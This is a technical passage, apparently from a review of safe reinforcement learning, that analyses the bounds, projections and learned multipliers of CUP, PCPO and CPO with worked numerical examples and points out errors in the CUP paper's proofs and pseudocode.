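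The same formula works for cost, with a third network for the cost values. Suppose that network predicts a future cost of 2 before the car turns into a crowded street, 3 in the street and 1 after it. On one trip the car gets through without a collision, and everything afterwards goes as predicted. With $\gamma=0.99$, the two TD errors are 0.97 and $-2.01$. At $\lambda=0$, turning into the street appears to add 0.97 to the cost. At $\lambda=1$, it appears to reduce the cost by 1.02, because the car didn't collide on this trip, and at $\lambda=0.95$, the value in the CUP experiments, by 0.92.

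If $V$ is exact, the later TD errors average to zero under the current policy, so GAE gives the ordinary advantage on average for any $\lambda$. Therefore $\lambda$ only affects the noise in the estimate and, when $V$ is inexact, the error that $V$ introduces.

### CUP's difference bounds

Yang and colleagues set out to extend CPO's bounds on reward and cost to surrogates that use GAE. They define a modified discount factor

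$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda},$$

which equals $\gamma$ at $\lambda=0$ and falls to zero at $\lambda=1$. For cost, their bound is

$$J^C(\pi)-J^C(\pi_k)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\lambda},\,u\sim\pi}\Big[A_C^{\mathrm{GAE}}(s,u)+2\iota\,\epsilon_C\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\Big],$$

where, with $|S|$ for the number of states,

$$\iota=\frac{\tilde\gamma\,\big(\gamma\lambda(|S|-1)+1\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

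The reward version is a lower bound with the signs reversed. Here $\epsilon_C$ is the average absolute TD error under the new policy, in the state where that average is largest. The states come from a distribution $d^{\lambda}$, which the paper defines through a process that jumps ahead a random number of steps at a time. It works out to a simple mixture,

$$d^{\lambda}=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,d^{\pi_k}+\lambda(1-\gamma)\,\rho_0}{1-\gamma\lambda},$$

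where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the ordinary distribution $d^{\pi_k}$ has a weight of 84 per cent and the starting states have the other 16.

At $\lambda=0$, the mixture is $d^{\pi_k}$, $\iota$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound matches CPO's except for a small difference in $\epsilon_C$. CPO averages over actions before taking the absolute value, so its $\epsilon_C$ is never larger than CUP's and is zero when the two policies agree.

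The bound can fail for larger $\lambda$. One example is a problem with one state and two actions, with costs 1 and 0, where $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$. Raising the probability of the costly action from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the expected discounted cost from 1 to 2, but the bound allows a rise of only 0.35.

The derivation begins with a weighted sum of advantages at successive steps, with the new policy choosing every action. The final bound replaces this sum with GAE computed from the old policy's data, where the new policy chooses only the first action, so the later terms average to zero. But the factor in front has already shrunk from 100 to 5.95 to allow for those terms, so the bound counts only a fraction of the change in cost.

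When the values are exact, GAE averages to the ordinary advantage, so CPO's bound justifies using GAE in CPO or CUP without any extension. A useful extension would have to account for errors in $V$, which neither CPO's bound nor CUP's does. The first version of *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), where the name stood for Conservative Update Policy, claimed a tighter bound than CPO's, with a constant that shrinks as the number of states grows.

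### The reward step and the projection

By Pinsker's inequality, the root of the KL divergence controls the error term in the bound, so CUP uses that root as a penalty. Its reward step is

$$\pi_{k+\frac12}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\lambda},\,u\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\mathrm{GAE}}(s,u)\big]-\alpha\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k,\pi)},$$

and its projection is

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ D(\pi,\pi_{k+\frac12})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J^C(\pi)+\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k,\pi)}\le h.$$

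The surrogate cost $\hat J^C$ now uses GAE, the distribution $d^{\lambda}$ and the factor $1/(1-\tilde\gamma)$. The weight $\alpha$ replaces PCPO's trust region. The weight $\beta$ adds a safety margin that PCPO lacks, and this margin grows with the distance from the old policy.

A penalty on the square root of the KL divergence behaves differently from a trust region. In PCPO's worked example, the largest gain in linearised reward from a step with KL divergence $D$ is $\sqrt{2D\,g^{T}H^{-1}g}$, or $8\sqrt D$. CUP's objective is then $(8-\alpha)\sqrt D$. The policy does not move if $\alpha$ is above 8. If $\alpha$ is below 8, the objective keeps growing with $D$, and the step ends only where the linear and quadratic approximations break down.

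The same jump occurs in the exact problem. Suppose a policy in a one-state problem has probability 0.1 of choosing an action that gives reward 1, and otherwise gets no reward. The best new probability is still 0.1 when $\alpha=0.7$, but it is 0.72 when $\alpha=0.6$. No value of $\alpha$ produces a small step, so a designer who wants one must limit the reward step in some other way.

The margin coefficient $\beta$ has a threshold too. In the worked example, a step with KL divergence $D$ can lower the linearised cost by at most $\sqrt{2D\,a^{T}H^{-1}a}$, which is about $3.16\sqrt D$. If $\beta$ is above 3.16, every step increases the margin by more than it lowers the cost. A policy exactly at the limit must then stay where it is, and for a policy above the limit the projection has no solution. A smaller $\beta$ can still force a large step. If the old policy exceeds the limit by 0.1, the nearest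 allowed policy has a KL divergence from it of 0.001 when $\beta=0$, but 0.38 when $\beta=3$.

### What convexity the multiplier form needs

To solve the projection with gradient steps, Yang and colleagues move the constraint into the objective:

$$\max_{\nu\ge0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \Big\{D(\pi,\pi_{k+\frac12})+\nu\Big(\hat J^C(\pi)+\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k,\pi)}-h\Big)\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\nu$, the inner problem is to find a policy that is close to the intermediate one and has a low surrogate cost. Solving the outer problem raises $\nu$ while that policy's surrogate cost is over the limit. According to Theorem 3 of the CUP paper, the two nested problems together are equivalent to the projection.

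The value of the max-min problem never exceeds that of the projection. The two are guaranteed to be equal if the distance and the constraint function are both convex and some policy strictly satisfies the constraint (Slater's condition).

Yang and colleagues treat the problem as convex over policies. The KL divergence from the intermediate policy and the surrogate cost are both convex in the action probabilities, but the square root of the KL divergence is not. Suppose a policy brakes a car with probability 0.1. For a new policy that brakes with probability 0.3, the square root of the KL divergence is 0.341. For a policy halfway between the two, which brakes with probability 0.2, it is 0.192, but convexity would require at most half of 0.341.

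This can split the constraint set into pieces. Suppose the car is at its cost limit, each unit of braking probability lowers the cost by 1.8, and $\beta=1$. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the cost by 0.36 and adds a margin of 0.341, so the new policy satisfies the constraint. Raising it only to 0.2 lowers the cost by 0.18 but adds a margin of 0.192, so that policy violates the constraint, even though it lies between the old policy and the larger change, which both satisfy it. The problem disappears when $\beta=0$.

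The argument for Slater's condition is also wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that the condition always holds because the constraint function is zero at the old policy. The cost advantages and the KL divergence are zero there, but the function also contains $J^C(\pi_k)$. The old policy therefore strictly satisfies the constraint only if its cost is below $h$. If its cost is above $h$, some other policy must do so, and with a large $\beta$ there may be none.

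As with PCPO's exact problems, the projection can also be non-convex in the parameters of a neural network, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The equivalence therefore holds when $\beta=0$, the policy class can represent any action probabilities, and some policy satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. For the network that CUP trains, the multiplier form is a heuristic, though a common one. PCPO's half-space avoids this problem, but it relies on a linear approximation.

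### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Write $\chi$ for the average KL divergence between the old policy and the intermediate one. According to Theorem 2 of the CUP paper, each update satisfies

$$J^R(\pi_{k+1})-J^R(\pi_k)\ \ge\ -\frac{\iota\,\alpha\sqrt{2\chi}}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\epsilon_R,\qquad J^C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ h+\frac{\iota\,\beta\sqrt{2\chi}}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\epsilon_C.$$

The constant $\iota$ depends strongly on $\lambda$ and on the number of states. With $\gamma=0.99$ it takes these values:

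| $\lambda$ | $\tilde\gamma$ | $\iota$ with 100 states | $\iota$ with 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 4,900 | 485,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 7,800 | 782,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem also divides by $1-\tilde\gamma$. With 100 states, the whole factor is then 9,900 at $\lambda=0$ and about 46,600 at $\lambda=0.95$. In a continuous state space, $\iota$ has no finite value for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. CUP's experiments use simulated robots with continuous states and $\lambda=0.95$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

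The number of states appears because one step in the proof sums the change in policy over every state, however rarely the car visits it. This step is unnecessary because $d^{\lambda}$ mixes $d^{\pi_k}$ with fixed starting states. A new policy therefore shifts $d^{\lambda}$ by no more than it shifts $d^{\pi_k}$, and the usual bound on that shift does not depend on the number of states.

The last row of the table has the opposite problem. At $\lambda=1$ the constant is zero, which would imply that no update could ever break the constraint, but the crowded-street example shows that no choice of $\lambda$ makes a surrogate exact. The proof corrects for the new policy's action at each step but not for the earlier actions that brought the car to that state.

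### Does a smaller α or β make CUP safer?

Yang and colleagues remark that if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ go to zero during training, Theorem 2 implies monotonic improvement in reward and safety in the limit. This is surprising because CUP would become safe by removing both the penalty that keeps the reward step short ($\alpha$) and the safety margin ($\beta$).

$\chi$ grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, which could cancel the benefit. In the one-state example with a reward of 1, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the new probability from 0.974 to 0.998 and $\chi$ from 3.0 to 5.3. The product $\alpha\sqrt\chi$ still falls from 0.17 to 0.02, so the bound tightens here even though the steps get longer.

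The main problems are in the proof, in Appendix G. It applies the difference bounds, which contain neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$, and then inserts $\alpha$ into the reward error term and $\beta$ into the cost error term without explaining why. It also assumes that the current policy satisfies the constraint, which the theorem does not state as a condition, and it drops the change in surrogate reward, as PCPO's proof does.

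At $\lambda=0$, where the difference bound is sound, combining it correctly with the projection's constraint gives

$$J^C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ h+\Big(\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\beta\Big)\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k,\pi_{k+1})}.$$

$\beta$ now has a minus sign, as a safety margin should. Increasing $\beta$ tightens the bound, and a large enough value rules out any violation. At $\gamma=0.99$, that requires about $14{,}000\,\epsilon_C$, the worst-case margin that Achiam and colleagues rejected as impractical for CPO. In the worked example, this margin would stop the policy from moving whenever $\epsilon_C$ is above roughly 0.0002.

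The crowded street example also shows that $\beta=0$ is not safe. Suppose the cost limit is 0.15, and both turning into the street and driving fast there earn reward. Suppose also that $\alpha$ is so small that the reward step raises both probabilities from 0.1 to almost 1. The old policy rarely enters the street, so changes to behavior there add little to the average KL divergence. The projection therefore keeps the probability of turning close to 1 and lowers the probability of driving fast to about 0.6. The surrogate cost is then exactly at the limit, but the true cost is about 0.6, even though Theorem 2 with $\beta=0$ allows no violation.

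### The reward step in practice

The practical algorithm that Yang and colleagues describe drops both weights. Its reward step uses the objective of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a first-order successor to TRPO. PPO computes the ratio $\pi(u|s)/\pi_k(u|s)$ for each recorded action. Raising this ratio above, say, 1.2 for an action with a positive advantage does not improve the objective further, and neither does lowering it below 0.8 for an action with a negative advantage. This clipping removes the incentive for a long step without forbidding one, and it avoids the all-or-nothing behaviour of the root penalty.

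The printed pseudocode, however, subtracts the clipped term from the surrogate reward instead of taking the smaller of the two. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the new policy, so nothing would limit the step. This is presumably a misprint, since the text explains clipping correctly. But the list of settings has no clipping coefficient for CUP. It does have a trust region bound of 0.02 and a "temperature" of 1.5, neither of which appears in the pseudocode. Both values are the same as those for FOCOPS, a rival method in the experiments. It is hard to tell from the paper alone which reward step produced the published results.

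### The learned multiplier

For the projection, the practical algorithm minimises

$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+\frac12},\pi)+\nu\,\frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\pi(u|s)}{\pi_k(u|s)}\hat A_C\Big]$$

over the recorded states and actions. The limit $h$ does not appear in this objective, and neither does $\beta$. The limit enters only through the multiplier, which follows the usual rule for a learned penalty. Each update adds the measured violation of the current policy times a learning rate, 0.01 in the experiments, and keeps $\nu$ from going below zero. The multiplier starts at zero, and the settings cap it at 2.

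Yang and colleagues derive this rule from the multiplier form of the projection. The correct gradient for $\nu$ is the candidate policy's violation, which is the current violation plus the change in surrogate cost. They drop the change, arguing that it should be near zero because the new policy is close to the old one. But the projection is meant to correct that change. In the worked example, the current violation is zero and the reward step adds 0.3 to the cost. PCPO removes this increase, whereas CUP's rule uses only the current violation and so leaves $\nu$ unchanged.

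OmniSafe's implementation of CUP (2023) follows the same plan. Its CUP class inherits from the library's PPO class. Each update first adjusts the multiplier using the average episode cost, then runs the inherited PPO update as the reward step. A second round of gradient steps then minimises the projection objective. The algorithm object stores the multiplier and keeps its value from one update to the next.

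The second round starts from the parameters PPO has just produced. In the paper's equations, it starts again from the old parameters $\theta_k$, where the square root of the KL divergence has a sharp corner, like an absolute value at zero, and so has no gradient. OmniSafe avoids this problem by leaving out the $\beta$ term. It also puts the new policy first in the KL divergence, while the paper puts the intermediate policy first, but this matters little for small corrections.

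An optional check stops the second round early if the policy has moved too far from the intermediate one. CUP does not check whether the surrogate cost has reached the limit, so the second round can end with the constraint still violated, either because $\nu$ is too small or because the early stop cut the correction short.

### A projection or a penalty?

With the linear and quadratic approximations, minimising CUP's practical objective for a fixed $\nu$ gives

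$$\Delta=\Delta_{\frac12}-\nu H^{-1}a,$$

if $a$ is the gradient of the whole cost term. PCPO's KL projection has the same form, and the two differ only in how they choose the multiplier. PCPO solves for the value that puts the policy on the boundary, which in the worked example is 0.06. CUP uses whatever value it has learned so far.

When $\nu=0$, the intermediate policy is already optimal under CUP's objective, so the second step changes nothing, even if that policy is far over the cost limit. When $\nu$ is positive, the step lowers cost even if the intermediate policy is already under the limit, whereas PCPO would leave that policy unchanged. Yang and colleagues report that on tasks such as Ant and Hopper, $\nu$ did not respond for long stretches while the estimated cost was below the limit. During those stretches, $\nu$ was still at its starting value of zero, so CUP was simply PPO.

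To get an idea of the delay in the worked example, suppose the gradients stay the same from update to update, so each reward step adds 0.3 to the cost and each unit of $\nu$ removes 5. The policy starts at its limit with $\nu=0$, and the multiplier changes before each reward step, as in OmniSafe. The violation is 0.3 after one update and peaks at 1.35 after seven. It returns to about zero after 14 updates, but by then $\nu$ has reached 0.12, twice the correct value, so the cost then falls below the limit. In this simple model these oscillations never die out, whereas PCPO would stay at the limit throughout.

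In real training, the gradients change and the reward step has less to gain over time, so the swings may be smaller. But at $\lambda=0.95$, CUP's factor $(1-\gamma\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$ is 5.95 instead of the correct cost gradient's 100. The multiplier must therefore be about 17 times as large to make the same correction, which takes longer to learn. In the worked example, it would have to reach about 1, which is under the cap of 2.

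Learning the multiplier also helps CUP correct for constant errors in predicted cost. Suppose PCPO's linear model underestimates the rise in cost by 0.05 at every update. PCPO corrects the measured violation each time but then makes the same error again, so the policy stays about 0.05 over the limit. CUP's multiplier $\nu$ keeps growing while the measured cost is above the limit, so a constant error cannot cause a lasting violation unless $\nu$ reaches its cap. For the same reason, the wrong factor in front of the cost term changes how fast CUP responds but not the average cost at which it settles.

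The exact form of CUP is a projection with a safety margin. The practical form is closer to the learned penalty in Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, but it applies the reward and cost gradients one after the other and uses a KL term to keep the second step near the result of the first. It coincides with a projection only when $\nu$ equals the value PCPO would have calculated.

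## What does separating the steps change near the constraint boundary?

Separating the reward step from the projection doesn't change the update when the policy is well within the constraint limit. It makes the update shorter than CPO's on the constraint boundary and longer far outside the limit. CPO is the natural comparison because it uses the same $g$, $a$, $H$, $b$ and $\delta$ but handles reward and cost in one problem.

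### Ample slack

In the worked example, if the policy's slack is at least 0.3, PCPO makes a plain TRPO update and gains 0.8 in linearised reward. CPO makes the same update, because the best point in the trust region already satisfies the cost condition. If the slack is above 0.316, the whole trust region lies inside the half-space, and CPO can drop the cost condition from the start.

Neither method slows down as it approaches the limit. With a slack of exactly 0.3, both use all of it in one update, so any underestimate of the rise in cost puts the new policy over the limit.

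### Slack that the reward step would use up

When the slack is 0.1 ($b=-0.1$), PCPO ends at $(0.06,\,0.04)$, as calculated earlier, and gains 0.32 in linearised reward. CPO ends at $(0.14,\,-0.04)$ and gains 0.48. Both points lie on the linearised boundary.

Each update consists of the shortest move to the boundary, measured by KL divergence, and a move along it. The first part is $(0.02,\,0.08)$ for both methods. PCPO then adds $(0.04,\,-0.04)$, and CPO adds $(0.12,\,-0.12)$. In general, let

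$$g_\perp=g-\frac{a^{T}H^{-1}g}{a^{T}H^{-1}a}\,a$$

be what remains of the reward gradient after removing its part along $a$, here $(1.6,\,-0.4)$. Whenever the constraint binds, both updates have the form

$$\Delta=-\frac{b}{a^{T}H^{-1}a}\,H^{-1}a+t\,H^{-1}g_\perp.$$

PCPO sets $t$ to $\eta$, the step size of the reward step, whatever the violation is. CPO chooses the largest $t$ that keeps the whole update inside the trust region:

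$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta-b^2/(a^{T}H^{-1}a)}{g_\perp^{T}H^{-1}g_\perp}}.$$

With a slack of 0.1, $t$ is 0.025 for PCPO and 0.075 for CPO. PCPO's reward step goes to the edge of the trust region, but the projection then undoes much of it, so the final policy's KL divergence from the old one is only 0.002. For CPO, the divergence is 0.01, the most the trust region allows.

CPO gains at least as much linearised reward as PCPO here. PCPO's final point satisfies the cost condition and lies within the trust region, so it is one of the points CPO can choose, and CPO chooses the one with the highest linearised reward. The same argument applies to the exact surrogates if both methods solve their problems exactly.

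The argument holds only if PCPO's step lies within the trust region. If the policy starts within the constraint limit, KL projection ensures this in the quadratic model, but L2 projection does not. Take $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, $g=(0,1)$ and $a=(1,1)$, with the policy on the boundary and $\delta=0.01$. L2 projection then moves the policy by $(-0.71,\,0.71)$, and the KL divergence of this step is about 25 times what the trust region allows. The step gains 0.71 in linearised reward, compared with 0.14 for CPO, only because it leaves the trust region.

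### Exactly on the boundary

At $b=0$ the first part of the update is zero, and both methods move in the same direction. CPO moves by $(0.126,\,-0.126)$ and gains 0.253, while PCPO moves by $(0.04,\,-0.04)$ and gains 0.08.

The ratio depends on the angle $\varphi$ between the reward gradient and the cost gradient, measured in $H^{-1}$:

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{a^{T}H^{-1}g}{\sqrt{(a^{T}H^{-1}a)(g^{T}H^{-1}g)}}=\frac{12}{\sqrt{5\times32}}=0.949.$$

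The angle $\varphi$ is about 18 degrees. PCPO's reward step has the full length of the trust region, but the projection keeps only the part along the boundary, which is $\sin\varphi=0.316$ times as long. CPO loses no length because it searches along the boundary from the start. Stretching PCPO's final step to the edge of the trust region would give exactly CPO's step.

PCPO's shorter step makes the predicted cost more accurate, because the second-order error in a fixed direction grows with the square of the step length, as the KL divergence does. CPO's step has ten times the KL divergence of PCPO's, so if curvature adds 0.01 to the cost after CPO's step, it adds 0.001 after PCPO's. Two methods with the same $\delta$ can therefore differ in how well they keep to the limit only because one takes smaller steps.

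PCPO's steps also shrink near a constrained optimum, where $g$ becomes parallel to $a$ and $\sin\varphi$ goes to zero. In an earlier example, the reward was $-\tfrac12(\theta_1-3)^2-\tfrac12(\theta_2-3)^2$, the constraint was $\theta_1+\theta_2\le0$, and the best allowed point was $(0,0)$. Starting at $(1,-1)$, CPO moves 0.126 in each parameter per update and is within 0.05 of the optimum after eight updates. It then jumps back and forth across the optimum unless a line search or a smaller $\delta$ shortens its steps. PCPO closes about 3 per cent of the remaining distance per update, so it needs more than 90 updates to get as close, but it converges to the optimum without jumping across it.

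### Outside the limit

In the PCPO paper, Yang and colleagues write that CPO's update becomes infeasible when the current policy violates the constraint, meaning that no point satisfies both of its conditions. This is too strong. CPO's problem has no solution only if the half-space lies entirely outside the trust region, which is the condition their own diagram of CPO shows. The largest reduction in linearised cost within the trust region is $\sqrt{2\delta\,a^{T}H^{-1}a}$, so the problem is infeasible exactly when

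$$b>\sqrt{2\delta\,a^{T}H^{-1}a}.$$

In the worked example the threshold is 0.316, which equals $\sin\varphi$ only by coincidence. Achiam and colleagues derive the same condition in their appendix, where the trust region lacks the factor $\tfrac12$, so their $\delta$ corresponds to $2\delta$ here. They also point out that CPO can sometimes recover from a bad step without special measures.

For small violations, CPO recovers as fast as PCPO and keeps more reward. At $b=0.1$, both remove the whole violation. PCPO moves by $(0.02,\,-0.12)$ and loses 0.16 in linearised reward. CPO moves by $(0.10,\,-0.20)$ and loses none, because its longer move along the boundary offsets the reward lost in returning to the limit.

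CPO's advantage shrinks as the violation grows, because returning to the limit uses up more of the trust region. At $b=0.3$ the two updates are identical, and PCPO's step ends on the edge of the trust region. For $b$ between 0.3 and 0.316, CPO's problem still has a solution, but PCPO's step leaves the trust region and loses slightly less reward than CPO's.

At $b=0.5$ CPO has to use its recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the linearised cost as far as the trust region allows:

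$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{a^{T}H^{-1}a}}\;H^{-1}a.$$

Here this is $(-0.063,\,-0.253)$. PCPO uses its ordinary formula and returns to the linearised boundary in one update.

| Update at $b=0.5$ | Change in parameters | Violation left | Change in linearised reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO recovery step | (−0.063, −0.253) | 0.184 | −0.76 | $\delta$ |
| PCPO, KL projection | (−0.06, −0.44) | 0 | −1.12 | $2.6\,\delta$ |
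| PCPO, L2 projection | (−0.30, −0.20) | 0 | −1.60 | $5\,\delta$ |

If the gradients stay the same, CPO's joint problem has a solution again at the next update, and CPO removes the remaining 0.184. After two updates both methods are at the limit, with a total reward loss of 0.99 for CPO and 1.04 for PCPO with KL projection. The main drawback of CPO's slower recovery is one extra batch of driving with a policy 0.184 over the limit.

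A smaller trust region makes the contrast much larger. Yang and colleagues ran every algorithm at $\delta=10^{-4}$, whereas Achiam and colleagues used 0.01 for CPO. At $10^{-4}$, CPO's recovery step in the example reduces the violation by only 0.032, so removing a violation of 0.5 would take 16 updates. PCPO would still take one, but the KL divergence of that update would be 250 times the trust region's limit.

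### Faster recovery or reliable estimates

The trust region limits PCPO's reward step but not its projection, so a long projection can leave the region where the estimates are reliable. Theorem 3.2 of the PCPO paper accounts for the extra distance with a looser bound, but this doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

In a one-parameter example, a car drives fast with a probability that is a logistic function of the parameter. Driving fast earns reward and has a cost of 1. The probability starts at 0.9, the cost limit is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The cost curve is shallow at 0.9 and steeper in the middle, so PCPO's linear model underestimates the effect of a large correction. One update takes the probability to 0.096 instead of 0.5, and the policy then needs seven updates to return to the limit. CPO also needs seven updates to reach the limit, but it approaches from above and exceeds the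 limit until the last update.

If the only aim is to stop the violation, PCPO's overshoot is the better outcome. With a starting probability of 0.5 and a limit of 0.1, however, one PCPO update undershoots, reaching only 0.168. In a problem with many states, a long step also increases the error the surrogate makes by using states visited by the old policy.

One compromise is to remove only part of the violation in each update. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) derive the shortest step back to the linearised boundary, which is PCPO's L2 correction without the reward step. They argue that aiming exactly at the boundary can be too aggressive when the gradients are noisy, so they aim for a fraction of the correction, 0.85 on walking and running tasks and 0.3 on navigation tasks. Their algorithm turns this target into a penalty, but PCPO could apply the partial correction directly.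 At $b=0.5$, removing 60 per cent of the violation would put PCPO's step exactly on the edge of the trust region.

OmniSafe's line search has a similar effect. It would cut a PCPO step with a divergence of $2.6\,\delta$ to 51 per cent of its length. Ignoring the code errors described earlier, the shortened update removes 0.256 of the violation, less than CPO's recovery step removes. PCPO therefore loses its main advantage over CPO outside the limit when an implementation keeps the whole update within the trust region.

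Other researchers have changed CPO's recovery step instead. Agnihotri and colleagues add the reward gradient to it in ACPO, and PCPO's formula also keeps a reward component during recovery. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) describes a recovery update that lowers cost while preserving reward where possible. Preserving reward can make recovery slow. In the worked example, the step within the trust region that lowers cost the most without changing the linearised reward is $(0.1,\,-0.2)$. It lowers the cost by only 0.1, so removing a violation of 0.5 would take five such steps.

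*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* limits both the average cost and the risk of very costly episodes (the tail risk), and it has a recovery step for each. If no update within the trust region can bring the average cost within its limit, the update lowers the average cost. If only the tail-risk limit is out of reach, the update lowers the tail risk while keeping the average cost within its limit.

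According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced FOCOPS, CPO's approximations often produce infeasible updates, and the extra recovery steps and backtracking waste samples. PCPO avoids a separate recovery step, but an inaccurate projection can still leave a violation to correct with the next batch.

### Projection as a recomputed penalty

PCPO with KL projection takes a natural-gradient step on reward minus a weighted cost, as the worked example showed at $b=0$. In general, the weight depends on the violation:

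$$\Delta=\eta H^{-1}(g-\nu a),\qquad \nu=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{a^{T}H^{-1}g+b/\eta}{a^{T}H^{-1}a}\right).$$

PCPO recalculates this weight from each batch. In the worked example, $\nu$ is $2.4+8b$ when the constraint binds. A smaller trust region makes the weight increase faster with the violation, and at $\delta=10^{-4}$ it would be $2.4+80b$.

CPO's update also has this form, with its own step size $t$ in place of $\eta$.

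| Violation $b$ | PCPO's weight on cost | CPO's weight on cost | PCPO's change in reward | CPO's change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| −0.1 | 1.6 | 2.13 | +0.32 | +0.48 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | +0.08 | +0.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.67 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | recovery step | −1.12 | −0.76 |

On the boundary the weights are equal, so the difference in reward comes entirely from step length. As the violation approaches 0.316, CPO's weight grows without bound and its direction approaches pure cost reduction. Achiam and colleagues use this limit to justify their recovery step.

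PCPO is therefore a penalty method that recomputes its penalty weight at each update, so the weight needs no hand-tuning. In this example, a fixed weight of 2.4 would be right only at $b=0$. The recomputed weight can still be wrong if the estimates used to compute it are inaccurate.

### Lag in a learned multiplier

CUP also weights the cost against the reward, using a learned multiplier that can be far from the right value for many updates after a sudden change in the task or the policy.

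After CUP has settled at the limit, a change in the reward step can set off the swings calculated earlier for a multiplier that starts at zero. Suppose the robot learns a faster gait, so that each reward step raises the cost by 0.6 instead of 0.3. The correct multiplier for the projection doubles from 0.06 to 0.12. PCPO would calculate the new value at the next update, while CUP would repeat the earlier swing, with a peak violation of 1.35.

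A higher learning rate shortens the lag but doesn't remove the swings. In this calculation, raising the rate from CUP's 0.01 to 0.1 makes the violation peak at 0.45 after two updates and shortens a full swing from 28 updates to about nine. Achiam and colleagues tried rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for the learned multiplier in their comparison with CPO, and the higher one worked better. They warn that too high a rate makes the algorithm overcorrect and behave too conservatively. Yang and colleagues saw the cost of a learned-multiplier method fluctuate in their PCPO experiments, especially on point Circle, and attributed this to the multiplier adjusting too slowly.

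Belouadah and colleagues combine the two approaches in CSPO, which keeps a learned multiplier and adds a term proportional to the current violation divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. The added term acts immediately and disappears when the violation does, while the multiplier handles the long-run balance between reward and cost. The part of PCPO's weight that depends on $b$ acts similarly, but PCPO also recomputes the rest of the weight. CSPO is designed to correct less where the cost changes steeply. On a simulated humanoid, it took an average of 6.2 training epochs to recover from violations in steep regions, compared with 2.3 in flat ones.

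A learned multiplier does have one advantage, since it averages over many batches and so responds little to noise in any one of them.

### Noise and the missing safety margin

When the constraint binds, PCPO removes the measured violation. If a batch overestimates the violation by 0.05, the next policy ends up 0.05 below the limit, and an underestimate of the same size puts it 0.05 above. These errors don't build up, because each update uses a new measurement. But PCPO targets the limit exactly, so with symmetric noise and an otherwise accurate model, about half of the policies produced by these updates exceed it. The same is true of CPO when its constraint binds.

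In the earlier point Gather calculation, the cost limit was 0.1, and the measured cost had a standard error of about 0.005 with full batches and 0.05 with one per cent of the data. If the noise is normal, keeping 95 per cent of the policies within the limit would take a margin of 1.64 standard errors. With full batches, the target cost would be 0.092, only slightly below the limit. With the small batches it would have to be 0.018, less than a fifth of the limit.

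Noise can also push PCPO out of its trust region. With the gradients of the worked example and $\delta=10^{-4}$, a policy exactly on the boundary leaves the trust region whenever the measured violation is above 0.03. With a standard error of 0.05, this happens in about 27 per cent of updates, although there is no violation to correct. An error of 0.05 changes CUP's multiplier by only 0.0005. PCPO could average $b$ over several batches, but it would then react more slowly to real changes, as a learned multiplier does.

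Errors in the length of the cost gradient matter more as the violation grows. If the estimate of $a$ is 20 per cent too short, PCPO removes 125 per cent of the violation, and if it is twice the correct length, PCPO removes only half. When Achiam and colleagues trained the ant and humanoid robots using CPO with the GAE parameter $\lambda$ for cost set to 1, they greatly overestimated the length of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. A value of 0.5 worked best, and 0.92 was nearly as good.

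The simplest way to add a margin to PCPO is to replace $h$ with a slightly lower limit in the projection. In the worked example, each 0.1 of margin reduces the linearised reward by 0.24. This loss occurs once, when the policy moves to the lower limit, and later updates continue along the new boundary. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* instead uses a margin to allow a period of normal updates before recovery begins. This avoids recovery steps when the measured violation is only noise, but delays the response to a real violation.

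## Which other methods separate reward improvement from constraint satisfaction?

Several other methods also split the update into parts, but in different ways. SPACE projects the policy towards a baseline policy before projecting it onto the constraint set. FOCOPS and CVPO first compute a target policy that accounts for both reward and cost, then fit the network to it. CRPO makes each update either a reward step or a cost step, and CSPO replaces the projection with a penalty.

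### Projecting parameters and projecting actions

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) described two projections for safe reinforcement learning a year before PCPO. Both rely on a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a budget for future cost, with at most $h$ for the starting state. A policy keeps to the budgets if, in every state, the expected cost of the next step plus the expected discounted budget of the next state is no more than the current state's budget. Adding up these inequalities over a trajectory shows that the policy's expected discounted cost is at most $h$.

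This turns one constraint on the whole trajectory into a separate constraint for each state. In the simplest version, the new policy's expected cost advantage in each state can be at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the slack. With a slack of 0.1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 0.001.

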